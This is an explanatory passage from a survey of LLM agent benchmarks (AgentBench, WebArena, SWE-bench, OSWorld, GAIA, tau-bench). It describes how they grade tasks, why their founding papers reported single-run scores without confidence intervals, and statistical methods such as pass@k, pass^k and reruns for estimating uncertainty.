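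GPT-4 scored 4.01 on AgentBench, about four times the average for the models in the study. Claude 2 came second with 2.49, despite scoring 0.0 on web browsing. The previous version of Claude had scored 25.0 there, and an open model with six billion parameters had scored 11.0, so the zero was probably caused by something other than the difficulty of the tasks, such as the answer format. If Claude 2 had matched its predecessor's 25.0, its total would have been 2.76. Liu and colleagues reported the totals to two decimals, without intervals, and compared the models with one another rather than with people.

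They also sorted the attempts by how they ended. An attempt could end normally, run past the amount of text the model can take in, break the required format, choose an action that doesn't exist, or reach the limit on turns (or get stuck repeating itself). These are the percentages over all the models:

| Environment | Completed | Too much text | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
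| Command line | 75.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Databases | 37.9 | 0.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

"Completed" means only that an attempt ended normally, even if the answer was wrong. In the command-line tasks, 75.0% of attempts ended normally but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most failures there are listed as "completed" with no further explanation. In the household tasks, 13.1% ended normally and 13.0% succeeded, so "completed" there means practically the same as success.

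The table is more useful for the databases. Over half of the attempts failed because the reply was in the wrong format, and the strict grader allowed no second try. Some of those models may have been able to write the query. A scaffold that sent badly formatted replies back for correction would probably have raised the scores without any change in the models. Liu and colleagues suspected that some models were reverting to formats they had learned in training.

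### WebArena

AgentBench's saved web pages only let a model follow a path that a person had already taken. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead built working websites for *WebArena*: an online shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a site for managing software projects, and the administration pages of an online store. The agent can also use a map, a copy of Wikipedia and a few other aids. It starts logged in as a user with a history, such as more than 35 past orders in the shop.

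Most of WebArena's content comes from real sites, but anyone can run all of its sites on their own machines and reset them to their original state. The sites change only when an agent changes them, so WebArena avoids the drift that made ToolBench's scores unreliable.

WebArena has 812 tasks, made by filling in the blanks in 241 templates, an average of a little over three tasks per template. For example, the template "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one" gives one task with the forum and the project site, and another with the project site and the shop.

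WebArena therefore has fewer independent tests of ability than its 812 tasks suggest. This affects its error bar, because the simple formula for the standard error assumes independent results. Tasks from the same template still differ. For example, "Fork metaseq" asks the agent to copy one software project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires repeating the same steps many times. Zhou and colleagues looked at 61 templates on which GPT models had some success. GPT-4 solved every version for only four of them, and GPT-3.5 for none.

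The grader depends on what the task asks for. If it asks a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

- An exact match, for instance when the task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations.
- A check that the answer contains certain text, such as a customer's name and email address, whatever else it says.
- A judgment by GPT-4 on whether the answer means the same as the reference. If the reference says that a walk takes "2h58min", then "2 hours 58 minutes" should also pass.

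Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. Only 82 tasks use GPT-4 as a judge, and 49 of those only require it to recognise a date or a length of time written in another format. Its verdicts are therefore a much smaller source of error here than in ToolBench, where a model judged everything.

If the task is to change something, a short program checks the state of the site. One task is to post a question on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that its address is in the forum's New York section and its text contains "a car in NYC". Like OSWorld's cookie check, this check doesn't cover how the agent made the post or whether the agent did any damage elsewhere.

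Some tasks are impossible, for instance because the shop's site doesn't give the phone number that the user asks for. The right answer to these is "N/A". At first, the prompt told agents to answer "N/A" if they believed a task to be impossible, and GPT-4 took this much too far, giving up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. The researchers then removed that one sentence from the prompt. The published percentages translate into these numbers of tasks:

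| GPT-4 | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 776 possible tasks | 67 | 101 |
| Recognised, of 36 impossible tasks | 28 | 16 |
| Total, of 812 | 95 (11.70%) | 117 (14.41%) |

The paper's best-known result, 14.41%, comes from the run without the sentence. That score is higher, but the agent recognised fewer than half of the impossible tasks, so a user who wants to avoid made-up phone numbers might prefer the other version.

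For comparison, five computer science graduate students tried 170 tasks, each from a different template, and completed 133 (78.24%). About half of their failures came from misreading the request or answering only part of it, such as giving the name but not the email address. Their score is therefore weak evidence that the original tasks are faulty, though some may well be. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the score as a sign that many WebArena tasks can't be done, and uses WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that other researchers had selected for quality.

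WebArena covers a few kinds of website, with one example of each, and its map covers only the northeastern United States. Because WebArena has no live sites, it also leaves out the pop-ups, logins and bot checks that an agent would meet on the open web. Zhou and colleagues left those out on purpose because they would make scores impossible to compare over time.

### SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks and checks from work programmers had already done on GitHub, a site where they share code. Users there report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and often adds tests to show that the change works. Each issue paired with its solution in this way can become a task.

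SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from about 93,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each pull request had to have been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail before the programmer's change and pass after it. SWE-bench excludes tasks whose tests call a function that the programmer had newly created, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

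The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the programmer's change, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add. It never sees the tests used to grade the patch. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's change, while others passed both before and after it, and all of them must pass once the model's patch is applied.

One of the issues concerns scikit-learn, a library for statistics and machine learning. Its `HuberRegressor` fits a line to data that contain outliers. A user reported that it crashed when the input consisted of true-or-false values, though the library's ordinary linear regression converts such values to numbers without complaint. The grading works like this:

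1. The grader restores the old version of scikit-learn and installs it.
2. It adds the tests that came with the programmer's solution, including a new one called `test_huber_bool`, which fits the model to true-or-false data. On the old code, this test fails.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the grader tries a simple repair, and if that doesn't help, the attempt fails.
4. It runs the tests. `test_huber_bool` must pass, and so must nine older tests, for instance the one that checks that `HuberRegressor` still handles sparse data.

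The programmer had fixed the bug by passing an extra setting to a function that already checked the input. Claude 2 wrote a new function to convert the values and called it. Jimenez and colleagues thought this clumsier, but all ten tests passed, so the patch counts as a success. A patch that fixed the crash but broke the handling of sparse data would have counted as a failure, just as submitting no patch would.

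The second group of tests makes a noticeable difference. In an experiment where Claude 2 received exactly the files that the programmer had edited, it resolved 110 issues, or 4.8%. In another 26 cases, its patch passed all the tests for the issue but broke something else. Without the second group, its score would have been 5.9%. Jimenez and colleagues published the full count of what happened to the patches in this experiment:

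| Outcome for Claude 2 | Tests for the issue | Tests of existing behavior | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All pass | All pass | 110 |
| Resolved, but broke something | All pass | Some or all fail | 26 |
| Partly resolved | Some pass | All pass | 15 |
| Work in progress | Some pass | Some or all fail | 20 |
| No effect | None pass | All pass | 471 |
| Made things worse | None pass | Some or all fail | 436 |

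Unlike AgentBench's table, this one has counts and separates wrong solutions from right ones. However, it describes how the patches affected the tests, not where the model went wrong. It also covers only 1,078 patches, while the paper elsewhere reports that 1,441 of Claude 2's patches could be applied in this setting. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The tests are only as thorough as the programmers made them. About 60% of tasks have only one test for the issue, so a patch can pass without solving the user's problem. The median task has 51 tests for existing behavior, but these come only from the test files that the programmer's pull request edited, so a patch that breaks another part of the project can also pass. Jimenez and colleagues warned that running tests alone doesn't guarantee that generated code is reliable.

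In the first SWE-bench results, Claude 2 resolved only 1.96% of the issues, or 45 of them. Claude 3 Opus, added in a later revision of the paper, resolved 3.79%. Neither model was run as an agent. A keyword search picked some files from the project, and the model read them along with the issue and wrote one patch, without being able to open another file or run anything. In the setting where Claude 2 scored 1.96%, the search found at least one of the files that needed editing in only 35% of tasks, so the low scores reflect the search as much as the model. Giving Claude 2 the right files more than doubled its score, and showing it only the relevant parts of those files raised it further, to 5.9%.

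Each model also ran with different amounts of retrieved code, and the main result is its highest score, which slightly favors the model. Claude 2's highest score was 1.96%, and its others were 1.87%, a difference of two issues, and 1.22%.

SWE-bench has no separate human score. Every task has a human solution that passes the hidden tests by construction, but we can't infer from this how often a programmer new to the project would pass them after reading only the issue.

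All SWE-bench tasks are in Python, and more than half come from two of the 12 projects, the web framework Django (850 tasks) and the algebra system SymPy (386). When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 6.15% of the Django issues and 1.94% of the SymPy issues, so a different mix of projects would have given a different overall score. Some issues, including 32% of those from the plotting library Matplotlib, contain images that a text-only model can't process.

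Running all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks is expensive. Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only a quarter of them in some settings, and offered SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, for teams that couldn't afford the full set. Claude 3 Opus scored 4.33% on Lite and 3.79% on the full benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% and 1.31%, so scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable. Most later results come from another subset, SWE-bench Verified, and more recently also from SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark.

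### OSWorld

Xie and colleagues took many of OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks from forums, tutorials, how-to videos and courses. Too few of the examples they found needed several programs at once, so they made more by combining existing ones. The benchmark has 101 tasks that involve more than one program, and another 84 come from older benchmarks.

Each task has a configuration file that prepares the machine, since people usually ask for help when they are already in the middle of something. The file might download a half-finished spreadsheet and open it. It also specifies what the grader should fetch afterwards and which function should check it. The benchmark has 302 different starting states and 134 checking functions, compared with five checking functions in WebArena.

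Nine of the researchers spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark, and writing and examining the checks took about two hours per task. Two people who hadn't written the task then tried it, and four more rounds of corrections took over 400 hours. Xie and colleagues still expected some wrong verdicts and left removing them to future work. Later audits found errors in computer-use graders.

A few checks compare the agent's result with information that changes, such as a paper's citation count, so the grader fetches the current value from the web. This keeps the expected answer correct, but the task stops working if the website changes its layout.

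In OSWorld's first results, the best agent, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree without screenshots, completed 12.24% of the 369 tasks. GPT-4V, given both the tree and screenshots, scored 12.17%. The difference is about a quarter of one task, while the simple formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a margin of more than three points either way. Three other combinations of model and input scored between 11.2% and 11.8%, so these results don't show which of the five is best.

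Because 30 of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, an agent that replied FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would have scored 8.1%. Of the 26 combinations of model and input tested, 21 scored less than that. The OSWorld paper partly acknowledges the problem, reporting that some agents, such as Gemini Pro working from screenshots, gave up easily and so got credit for impossible tasks they hadn't really understood. WebArena has the same weakness to a smaller degree, since an agent that always answered "N/A" would score 4.4%.

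The results for groups of tasks need even more caution. GPT-4o completed 20.83% of the operating-system tasks when it had only the accessibility tree, and 41.67% when it also had screenshots. These percentages are consistent with a group of 24 tasks, so the score doubled because of five more completed tasks. Over the whole benchmark, adding screenshots lowered GPT-4o's score from 11.36% to 11.21%.

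Computer science students who hadn't used the programs before completed 72.36% of the tasks. They completed between 70% and 75% in every group of tasks, while GPT-4 ranged from 3% on tasks with several programs to 27% on programming and image editing. Xie and colleagues also had people try 100 tasks from WebArena. They completed 88%, about ten points more than the 78% Zhou and colleagues had measured. Chance alone would be somewhat unlikely to produce a gap this size, and the two groups of students worked under different conditions on different samples of tasks. A human score depends on who took the test and how, just as a model's score depends on its scaffold, but later papers tend to quote it as if it were a fixed property of the benchmark.

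### Why the first OSWorld agents failed

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents from several settings and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent would often describe the right steps in the comments of its code and then click in the wrong place. As a result, some agents clicked repeatedly near the target until they ran out of steps, while others accidentally opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and couldn't find their way back. The researchers also mention misread instructions and ignorance of the software. For example, an agent asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in the image editor GIMP tried menus at random.

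Only the mouse-click errors are quantified, and because one error can lead to another, the share of attempts that contain bad clicks isn't the share that failed because of them. The main results allow a rough check. The accessibility tree lists the position of each element on the screen, so an agent that has it no longer needs to judge coordinates by eye. GPT-4V's score more than doubled with the tree, so clicking was clearly an obstacle for it, but removing much of that obstacle still left nearly 88% of the tasks unsolved. For Gemini Pro Vision, adding the tree lowered the score from 5.80% to 3.48%, perhaps because the listing is so long.

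The agents also depended heavily on how the screen looked at the start. OSWorld took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did relatively well, with a success rate of about 51%, and moved the program's window, shrank it, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. A person would hardly notice most of these changes, but performance dropped by roughly 60% to 80%. Repeating the benchmark would never reveal this weakness, because every run starts each task from the same screen.

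OSWorld's main benchmark runs on Ubuntu with mostly free software, such as LibreOffice. OSWorld also adapts 43 tasks to Windows, where one GPT-4V agent completed 2.55%, compared with 4.88% on Ubuntu. With only 43 tasks, that difference is about one task.

### GAIA

Some of the tasks that OSWorld borrowed came from GAIA, which has the simplest grader of the five benchmarks. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are tedious rather than difficult for people, each with a single short answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne in early 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website, and the answer is 90. The grader compares the final answer with the key, allowing only for small differences in formatting, and ignores how the agent found it. The questions have three levels, based roughly on how many steps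 and tools a person needed. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. The researchers kept the answers to 300 questions secret to make cheating harder.

By October 2025, the gap was much smaller. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reran 23 combinations of model and scaffold on 165 of the public questions. Claude Opus 4 came first with 107 correct answers (64.8%) at a cost of $666, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 106 (64.2%) at $122.

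## Why the founding papers reported one number from one run

Few of the researchers who built the early agent benchmarks explained why they tested each model once and published the score without a confidence interval. Most accounts of their reasons are therefore inferences from the papers and from the justifications that later teams had to give for the same choice on conference checklists.

### What the papers left out

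Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the scaffolds differed, but not which score to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight about agents and four about older, static tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP). For each of five kinds of information, they gave a paper 1 if it disclosed enough, 0.5 if it disclosed some and 0 if it disclosed none.

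| Information | Needed for full marks | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Exact version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Tools, stopping rule, exact software image | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Named categories with counts, traceable to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
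| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

By this scoring, no agent paper gave the cost of running its models. AgentBench came closest, with a rough number of model calls. It also had the highest overall score of the eight, 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA shared the lowest, 0.20. The agent papers' mean is lower than that of the static-test papers because of several fields, especially cost and benchmark identity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to static tests, lowers the agent papers' mean, but those papers scored higher on it than they did on average, and without it their mean would fall to 0.36.

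One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the web version of the paper failed to load, so the auditor used the abstract and the project's GitHub page. Some of the scores are debatable. SWE-bench got 0 for its failure breakdown, although Jimenez and colleagues had counted what happened to more than a thousand patches. AgentBench got 1 for a table that gives percentages but lists most wrong answers as "completed". Still, changing one entry by half a point moves the agent papers' mean by only about 0.01, so a stricter or more lenient auditor would probably have found a similar gap. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't claim that the gap holds beyond these twelve papers.

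None of the five fields records whether a paper reported an interval. An appendix by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) is the better source for that. It appears in *FLYAOC*, a benchmark in which agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers. They name all five of the multi-step benchmarks described above (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) as influential benchmarks that reported single estimates "without formal confidence intervals or significance tests". They also note that τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, repeats its tasks to measure how consistently an agent succeeds, and that BrowserGym, a collection of web benchmarks, reports uncertainty for its success rates. The appendix is a few paragraphs long and isn't a systematic survey.

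The convention isn't limited to agent benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The experts' judgments were somewhat inconsistent, with agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

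*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 prominent AI benchmarks, including AgentBench, and found that for 14 of them the developers had neither repeated their evaluations nor reported any uncertainty. The benchmarks averaged 5.62 out of 15 for reporting statistical significance, where 5 means that the developers mentioned the issue but did nothing about it. Reuel and colleagues assume that developers of poor benchmarks don't know what a good one requires. That may be true of some of their 46 criteria, such as encrypting test data to keep it out of training sets, but it is less convincing for error bars, which introductory statistics courses cover.

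### The habit inherited from code generation

Bjarnason and colleagues trace the way researchers evaluate agents to earlier tests of code generation. The best known of these, HumanEval, came from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also set out a careful way to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The tester generates n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, counts the c attempts that pass the tests, and calculates:

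pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed. If 2 of 5 attempts passed, pass@2 for that problem is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that passed.

Code researchers used large values of n. *CodeGen* (2022) generated 200 attempts per problem. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most developers of code models report pass@1 but base it on very different numbers of attempts: StarCoder's developers used 200 for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. So the habit of making one attempt didn't come from these papers. Agent researchers kept the name pass@1 but dropped the repeats. Jimenez and colleagues, for example, had each model write one patch per issue with greedy decoding,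 in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text.

Part of the reason may be that pass@k makes less sense for agents. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out that a programmer can generate ten programs, test each separately and keep whichever works. An agent's attempts change the system it works on, so a user can't run ten and keep the best.

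They also built a script of about one megabyte that replays recorded clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. For each OSWorld task, they recorded one successful attempt by a leading model. The script then scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. OSWorld starts every task from the same state, so a sequence that worked once will nearly always work again. If the model gets k attempts at each task, the script can replay a success whenever at least one attempt succeeded, so its expected score equals the model's pass@k. On a benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues designed to vary the data and the look of the screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

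Once researchers no longer needed pass@10 or pass@100, they lost the obvious reason to generate many attempts, even though many attempts also give a better estimate of pass@1. This is an inference, since no founding paper describes deciding against multiple attempts. There were precedents for reporting more than one run. Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K, a 2021 test of school mathematics, compared its models over multiple runs and gave standard deviations.

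The influence of precedent on later papers is documented. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which measures how often scientific agents make things up, answered no to a required checklist item on whether it reported error bars. It defended its single runs partly as "established practice in large-scale agentic benchmarking", citing SWE-bench as an example.

### The belief that temperature 0 makes runs repeatable

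At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, so in theory a second run would be identical to the first and there would be no point in paying for it. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, notes that evaluators often treat models as deterministic in this way. *Tracing the Cascade* used temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it, to make single runs as stable as possible.

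AgentBench also used temperature 0, and SWE-bench used greedy decoding, but we can only infer that they did so for repeatability. The researchers might equally have wanted each model's most probable answer. Repeatability can't explain why OSWorld published one success rate per setup, because Xie and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, which makes sampling substantially random.

The belief was also wrong, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores vary between runs even at temperature 0. Identical runs would in any case have removed only one source of uncertainty, because the agent would still score differently on another sample of tasks. Some researchers argue, however, that a fixed test set has no sampling error.

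### The cost of repeated runs

The reason researchers give most plainly is cost. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports no error bars "due to the excessive cost of executing API-based models". Zhang and colleagues also attribute the founding papers' single estimates to cost, because each task can involve a long series of paid model calls.

For some benchmarks, the cost of repeated runs is a serious obstacle. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents real problems from AI research, and one complete run costs over $300 in API fees plus about $360 for a graphics processor. Five runs each for ten agents would cost around $33,000. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, running Claude Opus 4 on 165 GAIA questions cost $666, about as much as one ResearchGym run.

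Other evaluations were cheap but still weren't repeated. *Tracing the Cascade* calls the cost of error bars "prohibitive", but its entire evaluation of ten models on 1,295 questions cost about $350, so two more passes would have cost about $700. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini once in each of 16 combinations of scaffold and reading budget, and the costs they report add up to $299. It is hard to accept that cost was prohibitive for either paper, though time may also have been a constraint, since researchers often face deadlines.

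*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used repeated runs even though it is one of the most compute-intensive benchmarks. It tested agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Each attempt could take up to 24 hours on a machine with a graphics processor, so one run could use 1,800 machine-hours. The paper reports three runs for most agents, 16 for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o, with a standard error beside every average.

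GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of the contests with one graphics processor and in 10.2% with two, but the standard errors were 0.5 and 2.0 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Without the standard errors, a reader might have concluded that the second processor helped. When Chan and colleagues read several of the logs, they found no attempt to use it. They worked at OpenAI, however, so their example doesn't show that a university group could have afforded to repeat its runs.

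Researchers with smaller budgets can still repeat some runs. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, ran each agent three times per task, and *BC-Bench* (2026), which covers programming for business software, did five full runs. Both gave 95% intervals. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) kept costs lower by repeating only some setups. It ran each of its eight baseline setups three times to measure the noise, then judged the effects of its proposed improvements against that noise. It ran 15 of the 24 setups with an improvement only once and repeated the other nine, most because they used the cheapest agent and two because their results were borderline.

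Cost is a good part of why researchers ran their agents only once. It doesn't explain why they gave no interval, because the simple formula for one needs only the score and the number of tasks, which every paper already had. Zhang and colleagues got their intervals by repeatedly resampling the genes in their saved results, without paying for another model call. An interval of this kind misses some of the variation between runs, but it would have given readers a reason not to take small differences seriously.

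### Large gaps, leaderboards and marketing

According to Zhang and colleagues, the founding papers emphasised large gaps in ability and the ways agents failed, more than proof that one model was better than another. A single run was enough to show such gaps and failures. On OSWorld, people scored 60 points above the best agent, and the standard error of that gap is about 3 points by the simple formula, so no significance test is needed to see that people did better.

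This justification is plausible but inferred, since none of the founding papers is known to have given it. It covers only part of what they published, because their tables also rank models against one another, often on much smaller differences. On OSWorld, for example, the five best setups were within about one point of each other. The justification has also weakened as agents have improved. By October 2025, the top two results in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rerun of GAIA differed by one question.

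Leaderboards may have helped keep the convention going. If the table has only one column for the score, a team that has calculated an interval has nowhere to put it. This is also an inference, and the evidence for it is thin. The rows copied from BFCL's leaderboard have no intervals. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a standard file that researchers could submit with each result, but it has entries only for the main score's name and value, not its uncertainty. A leaderboard usually appears with or after the benchmark's paper, however, so leaderboards are unlikely to be why the first papers gave single scores.

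Companies also use scores to sell models. Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people who build, use or regulate AI systems, and report that model developers want benchmarks both to show them where to improve and to "encourage adoption by showcasing favorable relative performance". A lead of two points looks less impressive with an interval of four points on either side. This is a documented commercial motive, but there is no documentation of its effect on error bars. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes company charts that often show plain averages. When the charts do have error bars, these usually extend one standard error each way, about half the width of a 95% interval, and most have no clear label. A marketing department might prefer such charts, but they could also result from carelessness.

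The commercial explanation fits the founding papers poorly. Xie and colleagues tested other developers' models and reported single scores, while Chan and colleagues, who worked for a company whose model ranked first, reported standard errors.

### The case for a single score

A good argument for counting one attempt per task is that someone who asks an agent to cancel a booking usually gets only one. D'Oro and colleagues argue that success on a single attempt is what matters in practice. *BC-Bench* leaves out pass@k because its intended users wouldn't keep retrying until something worked.

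A rule of one attempt per task is also easy to follow and helps make scores comparable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that an accuracy figure without further details could come from one pass or from a search that picks the best of a thousand attempts. If every team follows the rule, that ambiguity disappears, although differences between scaffolds remain.

With a limited budget, one attempt per task can be the best choice statistically. If a team can pay for 1,000 attempts and wants to know how an agent performs on a broad class of tasks, trying 1,000 different tasks once will usually give a more precise estimate than trying 200 tasks five times, because repeating a task doesn't show how the agent would do on others. This advantage disappears if the benchmark has only 200 tasks, since the team can then only repeat them or save the money.

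The best evidence that single runs can be adequate comes from *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permissions. Its main results come from one run, but its developers also ran the full benchmark five times on five open-weight models and compared each single result with its five-run average. Across 60 combinations of model, condition and scenario type, the difference averaged 3.0 points. The choice of scenarios was a larger source of uncertainty, as one would expect, since each result is based on 45 pairs of scenarios and the simple formula gives a standard error of up to 7.5 points for a sample of that size.

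*SudoBench* acknowledges that the 3.0 points are a slight underestimate, because each run is included in the average it is compared with. If the variation follows a bell curve, the typical distance from the true value is about 3.4 points, and single runs of two equally good models would differ by nearly 5 points on average. A single run therefore can't reliably separate two agents that are 5 points apart, and readers can't tell this from a table without intervals.

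## How to put an interval on a benchmark score

The simple formula for a standard error needs only a score and the number of tasks, but it assumes that the tasks are independent, equally weighted and numerous. Agent benchmarks often break at least one of these assumptions. In 2024 and 2025, researchers adopted methods for such cases from survey research and the social sciences. By then, the main results of one new benchmark also included how reliably an agent repeats a success, which a single run can't show.

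### τ-bench and consistency

A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly once should handle it correctly again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see.

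In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she will take whichever option saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. When she ends the conversation, the grader passes the attempt only if the final database is identical to the one that results from returning the bottle and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

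This works because Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final database is correct. To find ambiguous shop tasks, they ran each task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those it rarely or never solved. The check still misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy but still pass. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

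The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeating a task shows whether the agent can cope with variation. Suppose the agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times. The formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, counts the ways to pick k attempts that all failed. Yao and colleagues instead count the C(c, k) ways to pick k attempts that all succeeded, which gives the chance that an agent succeeds every time:

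pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(m, k) ]

The 8 attempts at this task, 6 of them successful, form 28 pairs. Both attempts succeed in 15 pairs, exactly one succeeds in 12, and neither succeeds in 1. So pass^2 for this task is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%, while the plain success rate is 75%. Squaring the success rate is quicker and gives 56%, but this estimate is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the square by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

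GPT-4o, the best model in the study, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest. The actual result was between the two, so many of its successes were on tasks it sometimes failed.

Measuring pass^8 takes at least eight attempts per task. Yao and colleagues put the cost of a shop task at $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the customer, so eight runs of the 115 tasks would cost about $560. (They say that one run costs about $200, but their own figures come to $70, so the $200 may be for three runs.)

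A low pass^k shows that an agent is inconsistent, but the score still needs its own error bar. With 115 tasks, a pass^8 of 25% has a standard error of up to 4 points. Yao and colleagues made at least three attempts per task for their main results but reported the scores as percentages without error bars. For a separate analysis of failures, they took one GPT-4o attempt at each shop task, and 65.2% succeeded, four points above the average.

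### Reruns of published agents

A month later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran several published coding agents on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems. These agents write a program, test it and try to repair it if it fails. Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent five times:

| Agent | Published score | Average of five runs | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
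| LATS, with GPT-4 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 82.3–91.5 |
| LATS, with GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 78.7–83.5 |
| Reflexion, with GPT-4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 |
| LDB, repairing Reflexion's programs | 95.1 | 88.9 | 86.6–91.5 |
| LDB, repairing GPT-4's programs | 89.6 | 91.0 | 89.0–92.1 |
| LDB, repairing GPT-3.5's programs | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.7–82.9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.0 | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 |

In all three LDB rows, GPT-3.5 does the repairs. Five of the six agents scored lower than their developers had reported. Four of the published scores were higher than the best of the five reruns, though Reflexion's was higher by only 0.1 points.

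The last row matters most. LDB's developers compared their agent with GPT-4 alone, which they reported at 75.0%, so LDB seemed to add a great deal. But GPT-4 alone averaged 89.6% in the reruns. Model updates explain little of the increase, because a June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 86.5%.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested a much simpler approach. They called GPT-4 up to five times, gradually raising the temperature, and stopped once the program passed the example tests. This scored 93.2% and cost $2.45. LDB with GPT-4 in both roles scored 93.3% for $6.36, and LATS with GPT-4 scored 88.0% for $134.50. There was no good evidence that the elaborate agents did better on this benchmark than repeated calls to GPT-4.

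Chance isn't the only reason the published scores were too high. LATS left out four problems and ran only some of the tests on others, which by itself raised its score by about 3 points. Reflexion left out three problems. An interval around 94.4% wouldn't have revealed these omissions.

Kapoor and colleagues found several faults in WebArena, one of which breaks the assumption that tasks are independent. Its forum limits how often a user can post, so if an agent does several posting tasks in quick succession, the later ones tend to fail. This affected 30 of the 129 forum tasks in the evaluation of the STeP agent. The agent's score therefore depended on the order of the tasks, which no formula for the standard error accounts for.

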